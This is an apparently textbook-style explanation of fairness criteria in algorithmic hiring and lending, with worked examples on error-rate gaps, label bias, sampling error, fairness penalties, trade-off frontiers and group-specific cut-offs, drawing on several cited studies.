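An employer that ignores the missing outcomes may believe it has closed a gap that is still there. Suppose its old screen passed 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in Group A and 150 of the 250 in Group B. The employer trains a new screen on these past hires and adjusts the cut-offs until it passes 90% of the qualified hires in each group. The qualified people whom the old screen rejected look weaker on paper, and the new screen passes only 45% of them in each group. Of all the qualified applicants, it therefore passes (360 + 45)/500 = 81% from Group A and (135 + 45)/250 = 72% from Group B. The false-negative rates are 19% and 28%, although both are 10% among past hires.

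The remaining gap arises because the old screen admitted 80% of qualified applicants from Group A and only 60% from Group B. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this difference "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that if past decisions admitted qualified people from further down the ranking in one group than in the other, by a large enough margin, equalising the rates on the resulting data leaves a gap against the group that was already worse off.

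Their real-world example is New York's stop-and-frisk policy. They trained a model on police stops to predict whether a suspect was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they estimated its effect on the city's whole population, the figure was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

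These are estimates too, since nobody searched the people whom the police did not stop. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the racial make-up of each precinct. This assumes that, within each precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped resembled those they did not. Officers would say they stopped people who looked suspicious, and if they did, the true rates could be quite different. The example is therefore better evidence that a correction can fail than of how large the remaining gap is.

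### Biased labels

Even when the data contain a label for everyone, the labels may be wrong. If 50 of Group B's 250 qualified applicants are recorded as unqualified, the effect on the measured error rates depends on which 50 they are.

| Where the 50 wrong labels fall | Measured FNR, Group B | Measured FPR, Group B | FNR gap to Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 100/250 = 40% | 60/750 = 8% | 20 points |
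| Unrelated to the decision (30 advanced, 20 rejected) | 80/200 = 40% | 90/800 = 11% | 20 points |
| All among the rejected | 50/200 = 25% | 60/800 = 7.5% | 5 points |
| All among the advanced | 100/200 = 50% | 110/800 = 14% | 30 points |

If the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, they remove the same fraction of advanced and rejected people from the qualified total, so the false-negative rate does not change. The false-positive rate rises, because 30 people whom the screen was right to advance now count as errors. If all the mistakes are among rejected applicants, the measured gap shrinks by three quarters. This could happen if the same prejudice shaped both the decisions and the labels. The measured gap could grow instead if managers underrate the people they hire from Group B.

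Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out which fairness criteria still hold despite such errors. They considered a firm that uses biased data to set a cut-off for each group so that some rate is equal across groups, and asked whether that rate is still equal on the true outcomes.

| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false-positive rates |
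|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | holds | holds | fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group labelled qualified | holds | generally fails | holds |
| Scores too low for qualified members of the disadvantaged group only | fails | fails | holds |

Equalized odds generally fails in all three rows because at least one of its two conditions fails. Experiments on credit and income data mostly matched the results for labels. One exception was a German credit dataset with already high true-positive rates, where equal opportunity still held despite mislabelling of the advantaged group.

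When the labels understate how many members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, a firm under an equal-opportunity constraint raises the cut-off for both groups. Equal opportunity still holds, but fewer qualified people are selected. The result was worse without any fairness constraint. In the credit-score data, a lender maximising its own returns would have excluded all Black applicants, even when label bias was fairly low.

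Liao and Naghizadeh's result for equal opportunity assumes that a qualified person's chance of being mislabelled does not depend on their score, as in the second row of the worked example. This assumption is often doubtful in hiring. If the wrong labels are concentrated among low scorers, whom the screen rejects, equal opportunity on the recorded labels no longer means equal opportunity in fact. This is likely when labels are based on past hiring decisions, because they record anyone the employer turned down as a failure.

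*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test that can detect some bad labels without the true outcomes. It checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome, or reasonable stand-ins for it, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. On admissions data, an algorithm passed for gender but failed for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test is mainly meant to avoid passing bad algorithms, and a good one may fail. Passing does not show that the labels are unbiased, and the test does not estimate the error-rate gap.

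### Too few applicants

Accurate labels still leave sampling error. If the 2,000 applicants are a sample of everyone who might apply, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two false-negative rates is approximately

1.96 × √[ FNR_A(1 − FNR_A)/*n*_A + FNR_B(1 − FNR_B)/*n*_B ],

where *n* is the number of qualified applicants in each group, 500 and 250. The result is 7 points, so the gap of 20 could plausibly be anything from 13 to 27. With a tenth as many applicants, there would be 50 qualified people in Group A and 25 in Group B, and the margin would grow to 22 points. The interval would then run from −2 to 42, and an auditor could not rule out a gap of zero. Precision improves slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many applicants. A margin of 2 points would need about 25,000.

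Small samples also produce apparent gaps between groups whose true error rates are equal. If both groups had a true false-negative rate of 30%, samples of 50 and 25 qualified people would still show an absolute gap of about 9 points on average. A training procedure that penalised this gap would fit the model to sampling noise.

Only qualified applicants count towards a false-negative rate, so it is easy to overestimate how much data there is. Bommasani and colleagues included a position in their analysis of selection rates only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. With Group B's base rate, 30 applicants would include seven or eight qualified people, and the margin of error for that group's false-negative rate alone would be about 35 percentage points. The formula for that margin is unreliable for such small numbers, and methods such as Wilson intervals do better.

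A confidence interval also does not correct for biased labels. In the case where all 50 wrong labels are among the rejected, the measured gap is 5 points with a margin of 7, so the interval runs from −2 to 12 and misses the true gap of 20. Collecting more data with the same bias would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### Missing group data

An employer can't compare groups if it doesn't know which ones its applicants belong to, and it may be unable to ask. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-designing for Compliance* that the EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor hiring systems after launch, but that its exception for using sensitive data to detect bias covers only training, validation and testing. Data protection law allows the use of data on ethnicity or religion if the person freely consents, but applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer.

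Their solution calculates the gap without anyone holding the group data. After applicants learn their result, an independent organisation invites them to state their group. Its software converts the answer to a number and uses a random number to split it into two shares. If the code is 2 and the random number is 7, the employer receives 9 and the independent organisation keeps −7. Neither can work out the answer from its own share, and the software deletes the original. The two organisations then run a joint computation that adds the shares in encrypted form, counts decisions by group and releases only the totals. People who decline also get a pair of shares, so the employer can't tell who took part. The scheme protects applicants as long as the two organisations do not show each other their shares.

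He and colleagues ran the calculation on 1.78 million applications to a large European job platform, and it took about 46 minutes, which shows that it is practical at scale. However, the platform itself acted as the independent organisation and used age and gender data that some candidates had already provided, so the trial did not test whether rejected applicants would tell an outside body their ethnicity.

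Non-response can distort the gap in false-negative rates even when response rates follow the same pattern in both groups. Suppose that 60% of advanced applicants and 30% of rejected ones state their group. Among qualified applicants, the data would then include 240 advanced and 30 rejected from Group A, and 90 advanced and 30 rejected from Group B. The measured false-negative rates would be 11% and 25%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. Giving each rejected respondent twice the weight of an advanced one would correct this, but only if willingness to answer depends on nothing else that affects the gap.

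The calculation also requires data on who was qualified, which encryption does not provide. He et al. report that labelling candidates by hand is infeasible on a large platform, so companies have to use algorithmic matching scores instead. If the same score determines both who advances and who counts as qualified, the false-negative rate can be zero by definition.

### Résumés with a known answer

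Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by inventing applicants. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job advertisements and used language models to write a résumé meeting the requirements of each. They then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. One résumé in each pair has all the other's qualifications and more, so the better candidate is known. They asked nine language models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the better candidate or abstain. The table shows how often five of these models picked correctly. The ranges cover results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

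| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

A model can score below the 50% expected from guessing without preferring weaker candidates, because abstentions count as errors. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 94% of its errors. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored higher when the résumés were one qualification apart, but it picked the worse candidate in 65% of its errors. An abstention harms the better applicant if the employer then advances neither, which is a false negative. If a person reviews both résumés instead, the abstention only adds some review time.

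The researchers also added names, awards and memberships that suggested an applicant's race and gender. When one candidate was better qualified, the models favoured the weaker one, or failed to choose, at similar rates across the groups. This is the study's closest measure of an error-rate gap. When candidates were equally qualified, the models tended to favour women and Black candidates.

The test covers only easy comparisons. Two real applicants usually each have a qualification the other lacks, and the one with more of the listed qualifications won't necessarily do better work. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by 9 points on average. A model is unlikely to screen applicants well if it fails such a test, but it could pass and still reject many people who would have done the job well.

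## Adding the gap to the accuracy objective

An employer that knows its screen's error rates still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose it lowers Group B's cut-off until both of that group's error rates are 20%, the same as Group A's. The screen then advances 140 more people from Group B, 50 of them qualified and 90 unqualified.

| | Original screen | Equalised screen |
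|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 200 | 150 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 160 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| False-negative rates (A, B) | 20%, 40% | 20%, 20% |
| False-positive rates (A, B) | 20%, 8% | 20%, 20% |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.32 | 0 |

The equalised screen has no gap in either error rate, but it makes 40 more mistakes than the original, and precision in Group B falls from 71% to 57%. An employer that looked only at accuracy would therefore keep the original screen, and would choose the equalised one only if the gap were also part of its objective.

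### The cost of errors

Accuracy treats a rejected good applicant and an advanced bad one as equally serious. An employer can instead give each kind of error its own cost, *c*_FN for a false negative and *c*_FP for a false positive, and minimise the expected total. If an applicant has probability *p* of being qualified, rejecting them has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN, and advancing them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP. The employer should therefore advance anyone for whom

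*p* > *c*_FP ÷ (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

The cut-off is 0.5 if false positives and false negatives carry equal losses, and 0.25 if the loss from a false negative is three times as large. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, describe the cut-off as the false positives' share of the total losses. They also let the losses differ from case to case, since a lender, for example, loses more when a large loan goes unpaid.

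The relative weight given to false negatives and false positives matters even before a fairness term is added. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, trained a model to predict which of 150,000 borrowers would fall seriously behind on their debts, as 6.7% of them did. When both kinds of error had equal weight, the model missed all of these borrowers, so its false-negative rate was 100% in every group. This satisfies equal opportunity but is useless to a lender. When they weighted false negatives four times as heavily as false positives, the false-negative rate fell to 64%.

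In the hiring example, the equalised screen produces 50 fewer false negatives and 90 more false positives than the original, so it is better for an employer who considers a false negative more than 1.8 times as bad as a false positive. Such an employer might adopt it without caring about fairness. But the same weighting would also justify a lower cut-off for Group A, which could open the gap again, so closing the gap reliably requires a term in the objective that depends on it.

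### Limits and penalties

One option is to set a limit, ε, and minimise the error rate among screens whose disparity score is no higher than that. The other is to add the score to the objective and minimise

error rate + λ × disparity score.

The penalty weight λ is the amount of accuracy the employer would give up to reduce disparity by one unit. If the score is the sum of the gaps, the original screen totals 0.18 + 0.32λ and the equalised screen totals 0.20. The equalised screen is better when λ exceeds 0.02/0.32, or 0.0625. At that weight, each percentage point of gap counts as much as 1.25 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants.

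The employer could also advance only some of the 140 extra people. Suppose these people fall into three bands according to their chance of being qualified, and the employer advances the most promising band first.

| Additional Group B applicants advanced | Group B's FNR and FPR | Sum of gaps | Accuracy | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 8% | 0.32 | 82.0% | below 0.020 |
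| 40 people with a 45% chance | 33%, 11% | 0.22 | 81.8% | 0.020 to 0.061 |
| And 50 people with a 36% chance | 26%, 15% | 0.10 | 81.1% | 0.061 to 0.106 |
| And 50 people with a 28% chance | 20%, 20% | 0 | 80.0% | above 0.106 |

An employer that set a limit of 0.25 would choose the second row, as would one that set λ to 0.04. Each limit corresponds to some value of λ, which is the accuracy lost for the last reduction in the gap. This loss grows down the table. The first band narrows the gap by 10 points and adds 4 mistakes, because the people in it are nearly as likely to be qualified as not (45%). The last band also narrows the gap by 10 points but adds 22 mistakes.

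Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the fairness requirement, so tightening the requirement by another point raises that error by at least as much as the previous point did. Their proof allows the screen to randomise some decisions, and it covers fairness scores based on differences between groups but not ratios.

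A limit fixes the largest gap the employer will accept, no matter how much accuracy is lost in meeting it. A penalty caps the accuracy given up to reduce the gap, but the remaining gap could be any size. A limit is also easier to explain to applicants, because they can understand "no more than five points" without knowing the rest of the formula.

A value of λ is hard to interpret unless the score is stated too. The break-even value of 0.0625 becomes 0.125 if the score is the average of the two gaps, and 0.1 if it is the larger one. The weight *w* in Dwork and colleagues' joint loss corresponds to a λ of *w*/(1 − *w*), so *w* = 0.5 gives λ = 1. At that weight, one point of gap counts as much as 20 wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants, which is a very heavy penalty.

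### The best rule under an equal-opportunity penalty

The table above changes only Group B's cut-off, which is not necessarily the cheapest way to close a gap. Menon and Williamson worked out the best possible rule for a given λ, and Song and colleagues restate it. In the running example, the equal-opportunity version minimises

error rate + λ × (Group A's TPR − Group B's TPR).

It helps to multiply everything by 2,000, so that one mistake counts as 1. Take an applicant from Group A with probability *p* of being qualified. Rejecting them adds *p* to the expected number of mistakes, and advancing them adds 1 − *p*. Advancing them also raises Group A's expected true-positive rate by *p*/500, because the group has 500 qualified members. This widens the gap and adds 2,000 × λ × *p*/500, or 4λ*p*, to the objective. The employer should advance the applicant if

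1 − *p* + 4λ*p* < *p*, which means *p* > 1/(2 − 4λ).

In Group B, advancing someone narrows the gap, so the penalty changes sign. Group B also has only 250 qualified people, so each one changes the rate by twice as much as in Group A. The condition becomes *p* > 1/(2 + 8λ).

If λ is 0.044, the cut-off rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 for Group A and falls to about 0.42 for Group B. Song and colleagues scale the objective differently, so these cut-offs correspond to their λ of 0.1.

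An equal-opportunity penalty is equivalent to giving more weight to rejecting a qualified applicant from Group B than to rejecting one from Group A. Advancing an unqualified applicant still has a weight of 1 in both groups, but rejecting a qualified one now has a weight of 0.82 in Group A and 1.36 in Group B. Putting these weights into the earlier formula gives the same cut-offs as before, 0.55 for Group A and 0.42 for Group B.

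Part of the gap closes because Group A is worse off. Applicants from Group A with a 52% chance of being qualified would have advanced under the original cut-off and now do not. Since a point of gap counts the same whichever group moves, moving both groups' cut-offs loses the least accuracy. An employer that objects to this can instead raise only the weight on false negatives in Group B. Babii and colleagues express fairness through weights of this kind, and argue that it belongs in the losses rather than in a restriction on the decision rule. The drawback is that the employer does not know how large a gap the weights will leave until it tries them.

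The penalty in this derivation is also signed, so it keeps rewarding a higher true-positive rate in Group B after the gap has closed. If λ is too large, the gap opens again in the other direction. In Song and colleagues' credit model, the gap between borrowers under 25 and older ones was 13 points when λ was zero, nearly vanished when λ was close to 1, and reached 49 points when λ was 2. They attribute the later rise to the smooth function they used in training, whose effect on the scores grows without limit as λ increases. Penalising the absolute gap removes the reward for overshooting.

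λ also has a maximum useful value. When λ reaches 0.25 in the running example, Group A's cut-off is 1 and the screen rejects nearly everyone in the group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) prove in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* that the search for λ never needs to go beyond the larger of the two groups' shares, where a group's share is its qualified members divided by all applicants. That maximum is 0.25 here. An employer who wants to keep the gap within a particular limit can try the middle of the range, check whether the gap is too large or too small, and repeat the search in the appropriate half.

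### When the model cannot use the group

The employer may be unable to use an applicant's group when it makes decisions, even if it has the information for past applicants. The best rule then relies on a guess. If *q* is the probability that an applicant belongs to Group A, supposing that they are qualified, the cut-off is

1 ÷ (2 − 4λ*q* + 8λ(1 − *q*)).

With λ at 0.044 as before, the cut-off depends on *q* as follows.

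| Chance that the applicant, if qualified, is in Group A | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 67% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

Two thirds of all qualified applicants are in Group A, so an applicant whose features reveal nothing about their group faces the ordinary cut-off of 0.50. For everyone else, the cut-off depends on which group they resemble. A Group B applicant whose record looks typical of Group A needs a 53% chance of being qualified, while a Group A applicant who resembles Group B may need only 46%. The rule reduces the gap between the groups, but it sometimes favours a Group A applicant over a Group B applicant who is more likely to be qualified. It also can't achieve a better trade-off than the rule that uses group membership, because a model with that information could ignore it.

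To apply the rule, an employer can train one ordinary model to predict who is qualified and another to predict which group a qualified applicant belongs to, then combine their outputs. Menon and Williamson note that changing λ requires no retraining, since it affects only the cut-offs. They tested the equivalent method for selection rates on German credit data. It performed about as well as Zafar and colleagues' method, which includes fairness in training, and made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best rule has the same form for several protected attributes, with a cut-off that varies between applicants.

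Most methods that include fairness in training need λ or the limit to be set in advance. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company that launches a large language model some months before its regulator tightens the guidelines. Retraining the whole model to change one number would be too expensive.

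### The trade-off frontier

Every screen can be plotted as a point, with its error rate on one axis and its disparity score on the other. The frontier consists of the screens that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. Any other screen is wasteful, because it could be replaced by one that is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) found that when a designer can choose any rule, including random ones and ones that use the group, every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to the probability of being qualified, with a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that any other rule can be improved by swapping applicants within a group. Suppose a screen advances two applicants who each have a 40% chance of being qualified but rejects one in the same group with an 80% chance. Advancing that one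 instead of the two keeps the expected number of qualified people advanced at 0.8, so the group's true-positive rate does not change, but the expected number of unqualified people advanced falls from 1.2 to 0.2.

For selection rates and true-positive rates, this means advancing the people above the cut-off. That is not always so for the scores Wilms and Heitz also consider, which measure how much each group benefits from the decisions. For example, a medical treatment might have a benefit of +1 for people who have a disease and −1 for people who do not. Treatment then harms people on average when their chance of having the disease is below 50%.

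In the simulation, the decision maker gains 1 from each correct positive decision and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, so it profits from treating anyone whose chance of needing treatment is above 33%. The fairness score is the difference between the two groups' average benefit. To reduce this difference, the frontier rule first raises the worse-off group's cut-off to 42%, which spares some of the people whom treatment would harm, and lowers the other group's until everyone in it is treated. It then starts to withhold treatment from the members of the better-off group who are most likely to need it. This lowers the group's average benefit, while the decision maker still profits from many of the people it treats.

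A hiring equivalent would be a job that people leave secure work to take, and in which failure would harm them seriously. An employer that equalised the average benefit could prefer the weaker applicants in one group. Earlier work that Wilms and Heitz cite found that equalising precision can have the same effect. An employer that uses equal opportunity avoids the problem, because its best rule always advances the strongest applicants in each group first. But Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers one score at a time, so it does not establish which rules are best for equalized odds, which involves two.

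Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, plot the frontier differently, with one group's average error on each axis. Whether greater accuracy for one group must mean less for the other depends on the features. They call the features "group-balanced" if the rule that is best for each group gives that group fewer errors than the other. When the features are group-balanced, any improvement for one group along the frontier makes the other worse off, and fairness can't justify a proposal that increases both groups' errors, because some other rule has fewer errors and a gap at least as small.

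The features are "group-skewed" if one group has fewer errors even under the rule that is best for the other group. This might happen if a hospital keeps better records for its richer patients. In that case, the frontier has an extra section along which both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks. A designer who cares enough about equality could rationally choose a point on this section, though most people would probably regard that as levelling down.

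If the model uses group membership as an input, it can apply the best rule for each group without trading one group's accuracy for the other's. The group with more errors then has its lowest possible error rate at every point on the frontier, so the only way to narrow the gap is to make more errors on the other group.

Whether the equalised screen helps or harms Group B depends on whether all mistakes count equally or those that deny a qualified person a chance count more. If the original screen's accuracy is the best possible for each group, the equalised screen closes the 4-point accuracy gap by making more mistakes about Group B. But it also halves that group's false-negative rate.

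### Estimating the frontier

An employer that knew the frontier could tell how much of its screen's gap was avoidable. Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier's position depends only on how the probabilities of being qualified are distributed within each group, so the employer can find it without building the ideal screen. Sharma and colleagues turn this into a practical method for equal opportunity and demographic parity. It requires only each person's group and a "soft label", the probability that the person is qualified.

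Suppose four applicants from one group have soft labels of 0.90, 0.60, 0.46 and 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the screen advances the first two. The expected number of mistakes is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.46 + 0.20 = 1.16, an error rate of 29%. The expected number of qualified applicants is 2.16, of whom the screen advances 1.50, so the true-positive rate is 69%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.42 also advances the third applicant, which raises the error rate to 31% and the true-positive rate to 91%.

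The full method splits the data in two. For each value of λ, it calculates the cut-offs on one part and estimates the error rate and the gap on the other, and the results for different values trace the curve. In tests on real data, the estimated frontier generally lay below the results of existing fairness methods, as expected of a lower limit. Sharma and colleagues attribute the exceptions to a method that optimises a different bound.

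The weak point is the soft labels, which usually come from another model. If that model uses poor features, the estimated frontier shows only what is possible with those features. If it learned from biased labels, the frontier shows the trade-off for predicting the wrong outcome.

### Whether a smaller gap always costs accuracy

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although many organisations treat it as a fact. Cofone finds this assumption in a Google paper on regulation, guidance from a banking consortium and a 2023 call for research from DARPA, the US defence research agency, as well as in research in computer science, management, psychology and law.

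A fairness requirement limits accuracy in a narrow sense, because it rules out some screens and the best one left can't be more accurate than the best screen overall. Menon and Williamson also show that only people whose decisions change add to the loss of accuracy, and that each adds more the further their probability is from the original cut-off. In the running example, the 140 people whom only the equalised screen advances have an average chance of 36%, so each adds 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 mistakes on average, or 40 in total using unrounded figures. The loss is zero if the most accurate screen already meets the requirement, and small if most of the affected people are borderline cases.

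This argument makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the original screen is the best possible one, the labels used to judge it are correct, and the features stay the same.

Real models often fall short of the best possible combination of accuracy and fairness. Wilms and Heitz compared their frontier for an income dataset with the results of an existing method that trains for both. The trained models were less accurate than the frontier rules at every level of fairness. This could be partly because the frontier rules used group membership and the trained models did not. But the trained models were also less accurate with no fairness requirement, when the best rule is the same for both groups, so their designers could have improved accuracy and fairness together.

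Sakata and Fukuchi trained a model's representation of its inputs so that adjusting the cut-offs later would reduce accuracy less. On real datasets, their results were as good as those of methods that retrain for each level of fairness, and sometimes better, though they tested only demographic parity. Cofone adds that many models can have almost the same accuracy but different gaps, in which case an employer can pick the fairest with little or no loss of accuracy.

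In Song and colleagues' credit model, the average cost of errors stayed almost the same when the gap nearly vanished, at 0.0399 compared with 0.0401. This is limited evidence that closing the gap does little harm overall, because borrowers under 25 made up only 1.4% of the data, and even large changes in how the model treated them would hardly affect the average. About 220 of them defaulted, so their true-positive rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Song and colleagues also chose λ using the same results that show the gap closing. A "positive" here is a prediction of default, so the model became about equally good at catching defaulters of different ages, which is not the kind of equality that matters most to a reliable young borrower.

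Biased labels can make a fairer screen look less accurate than it is. The original screen makes 40 fewer mistakes than the equalised one because 90 of the 140 extra people are recorded as unqualified. If more than 20 of those 90 would in fact have done the job well, the equalised screen is the more accurate of the two. Cofone's main argument is that a model predicts a stand-in for good work, such as resemblance to current employees, so predicting the stand-in less accurately may mean finding good workers more accurately. This refutes any claim that fairness must always reduce accuracy, but showing that a particular employer would lose no accuracy requires evidence that its labels underrate Group B. If the labels were too generous to Group B, the true loss would be more than 40 mistakes.

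Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that equalized odds and equal opportunity can't conflict with accuracy because they are defined in terms of it. But these criteria require the error rates to be equal, not low. A screen that decided by tossing a coin would satisfy both, and the equalised screen satisfies both while making more mistakes than the original.

Better information can reduce errors and the gap at the same time. Suppose a work-sample test identifies 50 of the 100 qualified people in Group B whom the original screen rejected, without advancing anyone else. Group B's false-negative rate falls to 20%, its false-positive rate stays at 8%, and overall accuracy rises from 82% to 84.5%. This closes the false-negative gap, but the employer has to pay for the test and the 12-point false-positive gap remains.

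Liang and colleagues considered the opposite case, in which a regulator can ban or blur features but an employer that cares only about accuracy designs the algorithm. If the algorithm can use group membership, banning any other feature that would affect decisions leaves the regulator worse off, however much it values fairness. It would do better to blur the feature. If the algorithm can't use group membership, a complete ban can be best for some regulators. In college admissions, therefore, the case for dropping a test score depends partly on whether the college may consider the applicant's group.

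## Equalising error rates with group-specific cut-offs

An employer that buys its screening model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can change how it uses the model's output. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this so that error rates are equal across groups. Their method is a form of post-processing, which means it adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model itself.

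The result is a "derived predictor", a rule that uses only the model's output and the applicant's group, possibly with some randomness. To design the rule, the employer needs the output, group and true outcome for past cases, although summary counts are enough. The method therefore depends on reliable outcome labels. It also treats applicants differently by group, and US law bans group-specific cut-offs in employment tests.

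### Correcting yes/no decisions

Suppose the vendor supplies only "advance" or "reject". For each group, the employer can choose two probabilities: the chance of advancing someone the model advanced, and the chance of advancing someone it rejected. Call these *a*₁ and *a*₀ for Group A, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ for Group B. In the running example, the new error rates are

FPR_A = 0.20*a*₁ + 0.80*a*₀ and TPR_A = 0.80*a*₁ + 0.20*a*₀,

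FPR_B = 0.08*b*₁ + 0.92*b*₀ and TPR_B = 0.60*b*₁ + 0.40*b*₀.

Equalized odds requires FPR_A = FPR_B and TPR_A = TPR_B. The employer wants the choice that meets both conditions with the fewest expected mistakes. There are 1,250 unqualified and 750 qualified applicants, so the employer minimises 1,250 × FPR + 750 × (1 − TPR). This is a linear programme, because the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together, and standard software can solve it exactly.

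On a graph of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, each group can reach any point in a four-sided region whose corners represent rejecting everyone (0%, 0%), advancing everyone (100%, 100%), following the screen, and doing the opposite of the screen. The groups can have equal error rates only at points that lie in both regions. The best of these is where the upper edges of the two regions cross, at a false-positive rate of 15.9% and a true-positive rate of 63.4%.

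To reach it, the employer randomly rejects about 21% of the Group A applicants whom the model advanced and randomly advances about 8.5% of the Group B applicants whom the model rejected. The last column of the table shows the equalised screen from the previous section, which requires the underlying scores.

| | Original screen | Corrected using decisions only | Corrected using scores |
|---|---|---|---|
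| Qualified applicants advanced, Group A | 400 | 317 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants advanced, Group B | 150 | 159 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced, Group A | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced, Group B | 60 | 119 | 150 |
| False-positive rates (A, B) | 20%, 8% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 20%, 20% |
| True-positive rates (A, B) | 80%, 60% | 63.4%, 63.4% | 80%, 80% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% | 80% |

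Under the correction, about 83 qualified applicants from Group A lose their places by chance. Group B gains about 67 places, but only about 9 go to qualified people, because the employer can't tell which of the rejected applicants are qualified. Nearly ten qualified people from Group A therefore lose a place for each qualified person from Group B who gains one.

The loss of these 83 places is a clear case of the levelling down that *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* criticises, since the employer could have advanced the same 67 people from Group B without turning away anyone from Group A. Equal opportunity produces a starker result. If the employer has only the decisions to work with, the most accurate way to satisfy it is to turn away a quarter of Group A's advanced applicants at random and change nothing in Group B. Both true-positive rates are then 60% and accuracy is 78%, but 100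 qualified people lose their places and nobody gains one.

The best common point also depends on how bad each error is. It stays the same as long as a false negative is between about 0.4 and 3.8 times as bad as a false positive. Above that range, the best rule that satisfies equalized odds is to advance everyone, and below it, to reject everyone, because yes/no decisions contain too little information to do better.

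### Correcting scores

A score gives the employer many more options, because each cut-off produces a different pair of error rates. Plotting these pairs on the same graph gives the group's ROC curve, which runs from (0%, 0%), when the cut-off is so high that nobody advances, to (100%, 100%), when everyone does. In the running example, Group B starts at (8%, 60%), and lowering its cut-off moves it through (11%, 67%) and (15%, 74%) to (20%, 80%). Group A's screen is already at (20%, 80%), so the two curves meet there. The employer can therefore satisfy equalized odds with one fixed cut-off for each group, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

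The two groups' curves may not meet at a useful point. Suppose the score worked better in Group A, so that its curve passed through (10%, 75%), (20%, 85%) and (50%, 95%), while Group B's still reached only (20%, 80%). No single cut-off would put Group A at (20%, 80%), but a mixture of two would. The employer would advance everyone above the stricter cut-off, which corresponds to (10%, 75%), reject everyone below the more lenient one, which corresponds to (50%, 95%), and advance a random quarter of the people in between. This would move Group A a quarter of the way along the straight line between the two points, to (20%, 80%).

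Randomising in this way can move a group to any point on or below its curve that is still better than guessing, but it can't move the group above the curve, except where the curve dips below a straight line between two of its points. Equalized odds therefore limits every group to what the score can achieve in the group where it works worst. Adding another group can lower that limit but never raise it, so an employer that predicts badly for even a small group will make worse decisions about everyone.

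Equal opportunity avoids the problem because it equalises only the true-positive rates. For any target, say 75%, the employer can find the cut-off in each group that advances 75% of the qualified applicants. Two fixed cut-offs are enough, provided that few applicants have exactly the same score. The employer can then find the target with the lowest expected cost by comparing two trial targets, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating. This search works because the expected cost is a convex function of the target.

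### Deciding at random

Randomness can make a fair rule more accurate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are to accept everyone or reject everyone. Both have an error rate of 50%, while a randomised rule satisfies demographic parity with an error rate of 37.5%. In the running example, the only fixed rules based on decisions alone that satisfy equalized odds are also to advance everyone or no one. The better of these is 62.5% accurate, compared with 76% for the randomised correction.

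*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects three of the usual objections to how randomisation treats individuals. Randomising throws away information the decision maker already has. It is unfair within a group, because the people who lose are chosen by luck and not by how uncertain the model was about them. And if a correction only adds errors to the better-off group, no group has reason to prefer it. The last objection applies fully to the equal-opportunity correction above, but less to the equalized-odds one, which advances a few more qualified people from Group B.

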